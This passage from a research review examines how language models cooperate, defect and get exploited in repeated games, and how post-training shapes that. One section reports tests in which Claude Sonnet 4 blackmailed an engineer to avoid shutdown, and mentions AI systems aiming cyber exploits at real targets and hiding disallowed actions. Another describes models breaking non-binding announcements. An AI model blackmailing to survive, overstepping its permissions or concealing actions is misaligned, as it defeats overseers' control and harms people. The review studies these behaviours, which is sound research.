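To see how this works for k = 3, let X be (own score − 1) − 3 × (other's score − 1) in the round just played. If the extortioner cooperated in that round, it cooperates again with probability 1 + X/13. If it defected, it cooperates next with probability X/13. (Any divisor below 13 would produce a negative probability.)

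| Last round: extortioner, other | Own score − 1 | Other's score − 1 | X | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 0 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Defected, defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner's cooperation therefore changes by X/13 on average from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes cancel almost exactly, because a player can switch from defecting to cooperating at most once more than it switches back. X therefore averages zero, which gives the equation above.

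Suppose the other player always cooperates. If x is the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates, then x = (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x), so x = 7/11. The cooperator earns 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 ≈ 3.73. The same kind of calculation shows how some rules from earlier experiments would score in a long game against this extortioner.

| Player's rule | Player earns | Extortioner earns |
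|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Forgiver, Claude Sonnet 4's rule in Pal and colleagues' study | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's rates in Affonso's games (92.8 per cent after cooperation, 4.5 after defection) | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Tit for tat, or always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Retaliating against an extortioner lowers both players' payoffs, and full cooperation is the best reply. A player who earns 1.91 while the extortioner earns 3.73 is therefore not failing to adapt, unlike one who keeps cooperating with an unconditional defector.

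People retaliate against extortioners even when cooperating would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortioners, one strong (k = 3) and one milder (k = 1.5), and two were generous programs, which also tie the scores together but never come out ahead. Cooperating in every round would have paid best against all four, but the students cooperated 67.7 per cent of the time with the generous programs and 34.2 per cent with the extortioners. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cut cooperation by 10 per cent lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity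 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that people ended up cooperating about equally with both kinds of program when the games were long enough and they knew they were playing a computer.

### Five small models against the same programs

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models against these four programs, with 50 games of 30 rounds for each pairing. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The prompt gave the number of rounds and told the model to maximise its total score.

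The study has two main measures. Discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortioners. The drop after betrayal is the model's cooperation rate after a round of mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and the opponent defected. Tit for tat would score 1 on the second measure.

| Model | Type | Discrimination | Drop after betrayal |
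|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | Reasoning | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminder | Instruction-tuned | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the instruction-tuned models show "passive compliance", which leaves them open to exploitation. Llama fits this description best, since it cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The contrast between instruction-tuned and reasoning models is less clear, because Olmo, a reasoning model, told its partners apart less well than the instruction-tuned Gemma did. The students in Hilbe and colleagues'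 experiment had a discrimination of about 0.34, close to DeepSeek's.

A score near zero does not prove compliance, because a model that always defected would get the same score. The payoffs are better evidence. Extortioners gained a wider lead over the instruction-tuned models than over the reasoning models, whose games with extortioners mostly settled into mutual defection. But an extortioner's rule links the two players' payoffs, so when its lead widens, its opponent also earns more. The instruction-tuned models therefore probably earned more than the reasoning models, even though they looked exploited.

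In a 30-round game, the best reply to each of the four programs is to cooperate in every round except the last. A player who knew this would score about zero on both measures. The measures capture how closely a model's reciprocity resembles people's, which is what Jung and colleagues wanted to study, but not how well the model can work out a best response. The models also did not know their opponents' rules, and because an extortioner opens with a defection, a sensible player could take it for an ordinary defector.

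Qwen's written reasoning shows one way that a model can miss the better plan. It called the opponent's chance of cooperating p, calculated that defecting earns 4p + 1 and cooperating 3p, and defected. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but it treats p as fixed when the model's own moves affect it. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total. Qwen's discrimination rose by 0.27 and Llama's hardly changed. (The study's summary table makes the effect look nearly twice as large, because it sets Qwen's result beside the average of all three reasoning models without the reminder.)

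The prompt already stated the goal of maximising the total, so the reminder added a consideration that Qwen could use but had overlooked. Qwen now kept cooperating with generous partners, which suggests that, at least with these partners, it had previously failed to find the better move. It still soon stopped cooperating with extortioners, although constant cooperation with the strong extortioner would have earned about 55 points over 30 rounds, compared with 30 for mutual defection throughout.

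### Promises that mean different things

Different models can exploit one another without any special program. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Lie* with the diner's dilemma, in which five players order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill. Each player earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But whatever the others order, a player earns 3.8 points more by ordering the expensive meal. In each of ten rounds, the players wrote a private plan, announced a non-binding order, and then chose a meal. The prompt told them to maximise their own outcome.

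Five copies of Llama-4-Maverick earned 2.99 points each. A single Llama earned 0.82 among four copies of GPT-5.2, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which earned 2.62 each. These payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude majorities ordered the expensive meal almost every time. They also imply that Llama responded to the defectors, but far too little, still ordering the cheap meal in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude.

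Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama takes announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. In support of this, Llama's payoff among the GPT players fell to 0.23 when it announced last, after hearing all four of the others. Such trust is a belief about the other players that repeated broken announcements should have corrected, but the payoff gap lasted all ten rounds. The gap was much smaller in the other five games, where following a player's announcement gives that player fewer points.

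Claude and GPT did not exploit each other. Both ordered the expensive meal throughout and earned 2 points. At first they announced the cheap one, but within a few rounds they were announcing their real orders.

None of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but 15.3 per cent in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes. Claude broke none in that game. When Llama played the diner's dilemma with copies of itself, it broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements, but it did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which hurt nobody. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had stated the deviation in their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. The prompt encouraged this, however, because the models had to give a planned action and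 a planned announcement separately and saw their plan again before the final choice.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in mixed groups, a single agent playing the equilibrium made cooperation collapse among the others, and that play close to equilibrium frequencies overall could still include systematic exploitation.

Exploitation can also build up through small steps that a test of single decisions would miss. In Sinha, Das and colleagues' *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), 150 agents tried to reach addresses in a simplified New York while 100 others tried to talk them into passing billboards. All 250 ran on Qwen3-4B, another small model. The travellers refused more than 90 per cent of the bad advice when they received it. Yet even after the best of ten rounds of further training, 70.7 per cent of them visited at least one billboard.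 The measure counts every visit, whatever led to it, so some may have been accidental.

### Steering an opponent that is still learning

An extortioner leaves its victim with more than mutual defection would, as long as the victim cooperates. An opponent that can influence how the victim learns may take much more from the victim. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, rewarding each for its own points. When both learned in the ordinary way, adjusting after every game as if the other were a fixed part of the environment, they ended in mutual defection, scoring 1 point each.

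The researchers then changed one of the two into a shaper. It received running totals of past outcomes and adjusted only after five games, with the points from all five as its reward. Training therefore favoured moves that changed what the opponent learned between games, even if they lost points at first. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating. It finished with 3.96 points a round and its opponent with 0.10. These scores imply that betraying a cooperator earned about 4 points in this version, not 5. The result was much the same whether the opponent started out cooperating about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time.

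Here the opponent would have earned ten times as much by always defecting. It had learned a habit of cooperating in training, which the other player, the shaper, had arranged to benefit itself. The same method can benefit both players. When the researchers made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome but left the opponent's payoffs unchanged, the two learned to cooperate, and the opponent earned 2.86 points instead of 1.

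The experiment reveals little about models whose parameters stay fixed during use. It matters more for models that keep training on records of their own interactions, because a counterpart could influence what they learn. Gemma 2 2B is also very small, and it chose each move by producing a single fragment of text, without reasoning.

### Asking for a ruthless strategy

A researcher can test whether a cooperative model can also act uncooperatively by asking it to. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a way to do this on a large scale. A model describes a complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turns it into a computer program. The programs play one another without the model, which removes the risk that it loses track of a long record of moves.

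Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to four recent models and collected 25 strategies for each attitude under each of three prompt styles. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. The table gives the results for the plainest prompt, including how often the aggressive strategies cooperated with the cooperative ones.

| Model | Aggressive strategies' cooperation (%) | Aggressive earns against cooperative | Cooperative earns against aggressive | Two cooperative strategies earn |
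|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 3.00 |

The models can play uncooperatively when told to, but their neutral strategies behaved much like their cooperative ones. Claude's neutral strategies always cooperated with one another, and with aggressive ones about 29 per cent of the time. Such a model cooperates by default but can act otherwise.

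The ability to defect is weak evidence of capability, though, because a program that always defects takes no skill to write. The cooperative strategies are better evidence. GPT-5.4 Mini built retaliation into its own, which cooperated in every round with one another but in under 3 per cent of rounds with the aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies therefore gained almost nothing at their expense. The exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies. When the prompt described the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, they earned 0.99 against the model's aggressive strategies, which earned 1.80. The cooperative strategies would have earned slightly more by always defecting.

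Zúñiga Bolívar also had the models criticise and rewrite their strategies. In all four models, this raised what the aggressive strategies earned relative to the cooperative ones, which Zúñiga Bolívar interprets as greater aggressive capability. But Claude's aggressive strategies seem to have earned more because they became more cooperative. Rewriting shrank the gap in cooperation between the two sets from 56 percentage points to 16, and the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.82 against cooperative ones, which earned 2.77.

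A selfish player who expects retaliation should do that, so the rewriting may have improved Claude's strategic play. But Claude may instead have drifted back toward its default and diluted an instruction that conflicted with it. Matches against a program that always cooperates could distinguish these explanations. A capable selfish strategy would exploit the program after discovering that it never retaliates, while a diluted one would not.

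### What selection favours

To see which attitudes would spread, Zúñiga Bolívar simulated populations of 12 players, in which copies of high scorers replaced randomly chosen players until everyone had the same attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Even when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression never took over as often as the 67 per cent expected by chance.

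The payoffs in the table explain why. Aggressive strategies were competitive in individual matches but earned far less than the 3 points a round that cooperative strategies earned together. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) similarly concludes that extortioners lose their advantage as other strategies evolve. When two extortioners meet, they also end up defecting against each other.

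Errors weaken this protection. When the program reversed 10 per cent of moves at random, aggressive strategies did better with every model and prompt, presumably because an accidental defection sets off retaliation between cooperators. When there were both errors and an aggressive majority, aggressive strategies won 52 to 77 per cent of runs. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so a weak result could reflect poor programming.

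Selection has the opposite effect in large anonymous groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They prompted the models for either selfish strategies or collective ones, which put the group first. Across all the situations tested in a public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time and its selfish ones 8 per cent. The figures were 67 and 9 per cent for GPT, and 39 and 14 per cent for Gemini.

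The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. Besides the public goods game, they used a game in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and one in which greedy players can exhaust a shared stock, as in a fishery. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 for the group's worst possible result to 100 for its best.

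| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 (%) | Collective users, groups of 64 (%) | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 11 | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18 | 9 | 57 | 23 |
| Shared stock | 56 | 19 | 91 | 15 |

Players in these games saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not retaliate against a particular free-rider, as a player with one opponent can. Willis and colleagues add that a small group sometimes consists entirely of collective players by chance, and its high earnings then attract imitators. Larger groups also weakened the incentive to contribute in the public goods game. The pot always doubled, so a contributor got back half of each contribution in a group of 4 but about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

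GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both studies, and its results depended heavily on the setting. In the two-player games, its aggressive strategies nearly always died out from an equal start, but in the large public goods groups, its selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population. A company that tested the model only in two-player games would misjudge which strategies competition among users would favour.

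### Could refusing to retaliate be a value?

A model that keeps cooperating with an exploiter may be doing so on purpose, because it values the other player's points or objects to answering harm with harm. Retaliation can also express a value, as it seems to have for the students who paid to punish extortioners.

This account does not fit Llama-3.1-8B well. A forgiving player should cooperate after mutual cooperation as well as after a betrayal, but Llama-3.1-8B was less likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation. The written strategies also don't suggest that newer models see forbearance as part of being cooperative, since those models made their cooperative strategies retaliate. Llama-4-Maverick's losses are harder to interpret. It may have valued keeping to an agreement, although copies of it hardly ever did what they had announced.

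A better test would tell the model its opponent's rule and how many points each reply would earn. The model should then change its play if it had simply missed the exploitation, but not if it is firmly committed to cooperating. The opponent would need to be an unconditional defector, because even a selfish player does best by cooperating with an extortioner. Either way, exploitability is a problem in an agent that buys or negotiates for a user, because the agent gives away the user's money.

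### Do small models represent large ones?

The models in *SODE*, *CONSCIENTIA* and the shaping experiment have between 2 and 12 billion parameters, and frontier models seem harder to exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after a defection in Affonso's games, and neither it nor GPT-5.2 let the other take advantage in the diner's dilemma. Passive compliance seems to be a weakness of particular models, most of them small, rather than a general result of training a model to be an assistant.

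Stronger models may have the opposite weakness. A player who reciprocated at Opus's rates would earn about 1.10 points a round against the strong extortioner, while patient cooperation would earn 1.91. But those rates are averages over several games and opponents, and Affonso drew the fixed opponents from standard strategies in the game-theory literature, many of which are easier to figure out than an extortioner. Opus might notice over 30 or 60 rounds against an extortioner that its own cooperation leads the opponent to cooperate again, and adjust its play.

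## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

A common explanation for cooperative play is that developers train assistants to be helpful, and the helpfulness carries over into games. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of case reports on AI behaviour, lists cooperation among the tendencies that come from such training. Competitive instructions could override this cooperation, most strongly in a trust game and least in chess. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda et al., 2026) suggests a similar cause for GPT-4o's tendency to put others first. Testing the explanation requires comparing an assistant with the base model it came from. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base model.

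*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven open model families: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. The 21 versions have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, with 84 payoff settings in all, and were shown either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and included an instruction to maximise long-run points.

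The table covers the five games in which all players have the same two options. In the resource game, players take a little or a lot from a common source. In the donation game, a player can pay to benefit the others. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. In the assurance game, players choose between a safe payoff and a joint project that succeeds only if enough of them join. Each cell lists the base model first, then the version trained on examples, then the version trained on preferences or rewards.

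| Game | Cooperation with forty visible rounds (%) | Fall in cooperation as the payoffs favour it less (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58, 38, 37 | 2.9, 9.8, 10.5 |
| Resource | 65, 31, 23 | 2.6, 4.6, 4.2 |
| Donation | 54, 14, 10 | −0.2, 1.8, 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76, 47, 40 | 9.8, 10.2, 12.8 |
| Assurance | 87, 76, 78 | 0.0, 7.7, 12.0 |

On average, the post-trained models cooperated less than their base models and responded more to the payoffs, the opposite of what the common explanation predicts. They also cooperated less in a trust game. The exception was the traveler's dilemma, where high claims are the cooperative choice. On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, the average claim rose from about 40 in the base models to 67, then fell to 62.

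### The memory curse

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in how the number of past rounds a model can see affects cooperation. *The Memory Curse*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, tested seven models, some much larger, in four games of up to 500 rounds. As the models saw more past rounds, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21 per cent when it saw eighty.

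A long record keeps old defections visible. Suppose a partner defects by mistake in 2 per cent of rounds. A player who sees two rounds sees at least one defection about 4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²), while one who sees forty rounds does so about 55 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If the player retaliates whenever a defection is visible, the longer record makes retaliation far more common, and each retaliation is added to the record.

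To test whether the content of the record mattered and not just its length, the researchers took a trust game with eighty visible rounds and replaced all but the two most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Written reasoning could make the decline in cooperation worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated without written reasoning but did so 6.9 per cent of the time with it.

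Liu and colleagues then asked whether post-training strengthens this effect. Increasing the visible rounds from two to forty lowered cooperation across six games by 1.2 points in the base models, 8.1 after training on examples and 10.9 after training on preferences or rewards. Most of the strengthening came with the first stage of post-training. The estimates are imprecise because the comparison covers only seven model families. The published averages and spread imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0 to 14 points for the extra decline at that first stage.

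### What the base models were doing

An average near 50 per cent could mean that models weigh the options, that they choose at random, or that some nearly always make one choice while others nearly always make the other. In the public goods game, it was largely the last of these. The table below shows each family's average contribution over all payoffs, and the effect of the longer record across six games for the first and last versions.

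| Family | Contributed: base, examples, preferences or rewards (%) | Effect of longer record: base, last version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100, 38, 36 | 0.0, −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99, 36, 4 | +0.9, −9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 | 98, 38, 30 | +1.4, −12.9 |
| Mistral and Zephyr | 48, 54, 89 | +1.3, −4.4 |
| InternLM2 | 37, 39, 46 | −7.6, −2.8 |
| Qwen3 and Nemotron | 16, 53, 41 | −6.0, −19.7 |
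| OLMo 3 | 10, 7, 13 | +1.7, −8.9 |

In four of the seven families, the last version contributed more than the base model. The average fell only because of the three families whose base models contributed almost every time. Those three base models, like Mistral's and InternLM2's, hardly responded to the payoffs, and their contributions varied by less than 3 points across the whole range. In the resource game, cooperation fell in all seven families.

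A base model that cooperates almost every time may be responding to an action's label rather than to the game. *The Memory Curse* labelled contributing A0 and the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma A3. If *COOPSHIFT*, which reuses part of that set-up, kept those labels, a model with a strong preference for A0 would appear generous in one game and mistrustful in the other. SmolLM2's base model fits this pattern, cooperating more than 99 per cent of the time in all five games in the first table but claiming an average of about 4 out of 100 in the traveler's dilemma. Swapping the labels would show whether the model was choosing an action or a label.

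The same problem affects the result about memory. A base model that ignores the record of past rounds will not cooperate less when it sees more of it, so part of what Liu and colleagues call amplification may be the models learning to use the record. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families give the most useful comparisons because their base models clearly distinguished between games. Both base models cooperated about 2 per cent of the time or less in the donation game, where a player always does better in a single round by not giving, and at least 96 per cent of the time in the assurance game, where joining is the best choice if the others join. In both families, the longer record reduced cooperation more after post-training than before. The evidence that post-training strengthens reactions to the past is therefore better than the evidence that it makes models less cooperative.

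### Does a stronger response to payoffs mean better strategy?

The stronger response to payoffs rules out a completely fixed default, but it doesn't show strategic skill. In this public goods game, each of n players has one unit, and every unit contributed returns α to each player. If the others play grim trigger, contributing is at least as good as holding back when the chance of another round is at least

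(1 − α)/((n − 1)α).

At the least favourable setting, with three players and α = 0.4, the threshold is 0.75, well below the stated 99 per cent. A player who expected the others to punish in this way would contribute at every payoff Liu and colleagues tested. Players may reasonably doubt that their partners will punish, and this doubt matters more when contributing means giving up more points. But the post-trained groups earned fewer points on average than the base groups in both the public goods and donation games, so their responsiveness did not help them here.

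A second set of tests gave the models the same invented records and varied only whether the prompt described the round as the last or gave a 99 per cent chance of another. In the resource game, the prospect of another round raised cooperation by 6 points in the base models, 14 after training on examples and 25 after training on preferences or rewards. That looks like strategic cooperation growing with training. In the public goods game, however, the average cooperation rate was 73 or 74 per cent whether or not another round was likely.

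Liu and colleagues also varied whether the models saw real records from earlier public goods games. In an announced last round, where holding back always earns more, seeing the record lowered post-trained models' contributions by 12 to 16 points on average. A player who cared only about its own earnings would ignore the record then. The models seem to have been reciprocating or copying past behaviour, although the effect varied widely between model families.

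These tests also address a weakness of self-play, where swapping a base model for its post-trained version changes every player at once. A small change in willingness to forgive can then grow over 200 rounds as the copies react to each other. *The Memory Curse* offers separate evidence from mixed groups. When one player saw two past rounds and its partner saw eighty, the one that saw eighty cooperated less in the same game. For Llama 4 Scout in the trust game, the gap was 28 points.

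Testing only single decisions could misleadingly suggest that preference training makes models more cooperative. In one-round public goods games, versions trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 points more than those trained only on examples. In repeated games with a long record, they contributed 1 point less. In the volunteer's dilemma, the difference went from +3 to −7, and it fell in all seven model families.

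### When later training reverses the change

Developers often add several stages after preference training. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, from the base model through six stages of post-training. The table averages results across the five games from the first table, with forty visible rounds.

| Version | Cooperation (%) | Fall as the payoffs favour it less (points) |
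|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3-8B) | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Example answers | 45.5 | 12.1 |
| Human preferences | 38.6 | 12.6 |
| Following instructions | 53.1 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 54.2 | 6.8 |
| Programming | 53.4 | 12.6 |
| Software repair | 52.0 | 12.8 |

Training with rewards for following explicit instructions raised cooperation by 14.5 points and almost removed the model's response to payoffs. The rewards were for meeting constraints on its answers and had nothing to do with sharing or trust, so the change looks like a side effect. Later training on programs restored the response to payoffs without lowering cooperation much. This sequence suggests that a model's level of cooperation and its response to payoffs can change separately, though the results come from a single model family and the payoff figures have standard deviations of about 4 to 10 points between runs.

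The final version also responded differently to a longer record, even though its average cooperation matched the base model's. Across six games, including trust, both models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time with a long record. But the longer record had lowered cooperation by 10.4 points in the final version, compared with 6.4 in the base model.

### Can the result extend to frontier assistants?

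*COOPSHIFT* cannot show that post-training made Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro less cooperative than their base models, because the largest model it compares has only 8 billion parameters and training differs greatly between model families. DeepSeekMath, which had the largest fall in contributions, was post-trained for mathematics, so its result is weak evidence about training a general assistant. Zephyr was trained on preferences for chat answers, and its contributions rose from 48 to 89 per cent.

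Frontier companies also train their models' character in ways that these small models were not trained, so Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's written principles make Claude cooperative could still be right. But the results from the seven families show that turning a base model into an assistant does not, as a general rule, make it cooperate more. Anthropic could test Affonso's suggestion directly by running the same games on its base models and on each later version, with the labels swapped in half of the trials.

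### Training on payoffs and on forward-looking reasons

If ordinary post-training changes cooperation by accident, developers might try to train the preferences they want deliberately. Lu and colleagues took GPT-4o, which they describe as over-cooperative and weakly responsive to incentives, and trained two versions on examples from games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The examples included reasoning and choices calculated from explicit formulas. One version was trained to maximise its own payoff, and the other to weigh its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea economists borrow from Kant.

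In its standard form, this moral preference gives a player

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × payoff if both players made this choice,

where κ runs from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. Cooperation is better when κ is above one half. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting 1, so one third is enough. A player with κ above one half therefore cooperates whatever the other does, which makes this a different value from reciprocity.

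Training also affected how both versions behaved in new settings. In questions about self-driving cars, both favoured saving the larger number of people. Of the two, only the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family might be sacrificed. Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to those of a monopoly. Its cooperation benefited the other firm at the customers' expense, so a cooperative model is not necessarily considerate of everyone it affects.

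When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the equilibrium price, while the moral version charged considerably less. The formula doesn't easily explain the lower price. If both firms made the same choice, each would profit most from the monopoly price, so a positive κ should push prices above the equilibrium. The moral version may have also considered the effect on customers. Either way, it seems to have carried over a broader notion of moral behaviour than the preference in the formula.

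*The Memory Curse* used a different kind of training to test whether thinking about the future protects cooperation. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on written reasoning from the public goods game, choosing examples for their attention to long-term consequences rather than for the final move. With eighty visible rounds, contributions rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. Cooperation rose from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveler's dilemma, although the training included neither game.

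The cooperative option had a different label in the traveler's dilemma, so the model had not merely memorised a label. But 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so it may have learned a general rule to cooperate. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma stayed at almost exactly 100 per cent however long the record was. A forward-looking player should stop cooperating with a partner who always defects, but the self-play results don't show whether this model would.

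### How far trained character carries over

Evidence on larger models comes from training to reduce misconduct instead of from games. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model gave in in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

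The researchers then trained the model on examples in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice lowered misconduct to about 1 per cent, matching the effect of 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour.

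The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's published principles for the model, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved other parts of the answers as well as the reasons, so the experiment does not show that the reasons themselves made the difference. "Reasons" here means the explanations in the model's answers, since the training examples contained no hidden reasoning.

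Kutasov and colleagues found signs that earlier training had linked good behaviour to a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about Anthropic's principles, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training had included scenarios like the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

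Training on documents has given mixed results. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, documents about the principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and in a separate experiment the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a less successful attempt with a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but after reasoning training they scored about the same on most realistic conversations and showed no consistent difference in agent tasks.

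The two experiments used different documents, and OpenAI's model received no safety training afterwards, whereas Anthropic's later training also targeted harmful behaviour. Good documents may need later training that draws on them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists the basic science of generalisation among the current research directions of Anthropic's interpretability team, which wants to predict how training will shape model alignment. Lindsey also acknowledges that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so their training has not prevented all misconduct.

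### Measuring how shallow a habit is

These results let us define "shallow" training without guessing what a model understands, as training whose effect is large in situations like the training examples but small elsewhere. An experimenter can measure this by dividing the improvement on tests unlike the training examples by the improvement on tests like them. In OpenAI's experiment, the difference between the effects of the two kinds of document was clear in situations similar to the training material and close to zero in agent tasks. An experimenter can also measure how much of the effect remains after further training on something else.

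A habit can score well on both measures and still be a poor strategy. Mistral's training carried over to three new games, but a model that cooperates in every game and with every partner would be easy to exploit. To test for understanding, researchers also have to vary things that should alter the decision, such as the payoffs or the partner's behaviour, and things that should not, such as the AI's name or the order of the options.

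A developer could combine these tests by training one copy of a base model on cooperative moves alone, another on the same moves with reasons, and a third on advice to people deciding whether to cooperate. Each copy would then play unfamiliar games, some with an unconditional defector. A copy with a shallow habit would stop cooperating when the game looked different, and one with a broad but fixed habit would keep cooperating with the defector. If a copy cooperated only when doing so improved its outcome, its training would have taught it something about when cooperation is worthwhile.

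## Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a model's parameters can examine and change the calculations behind a move. This lets them test whether a cooperative model found the selfish move but did not choose it, or never found it. Few companies publish the parameters of their best models, so this evidence comes from models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, not from Claude or Gemini.

### Three tools

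A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each fragment of text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adjusts those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next fragment.

The logit lens applies this final conversion early, to the activations after an intermediate layer. When a model plays a game, researchers compare the probabilities of the two action words to get a provisional answer at each layer. They have to interpret readings from early layers cautiously, because the model never chooses a word directly from those activations.

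Steering changes the activations while the model runs by adding a direction, which is another list of numbers. Researchers often find the direction by averaging the activations over two kinds of prompt, such as generous and selfish, and subtracting one average from the other. If x is the activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, steering replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. Clamping replaces x with x − (x·v)v + cv, which sets the component along v to c, whatever it was before. If that component was 2, steering with α = 5 makes it 7, while clamping with c = 5 makes it 5.

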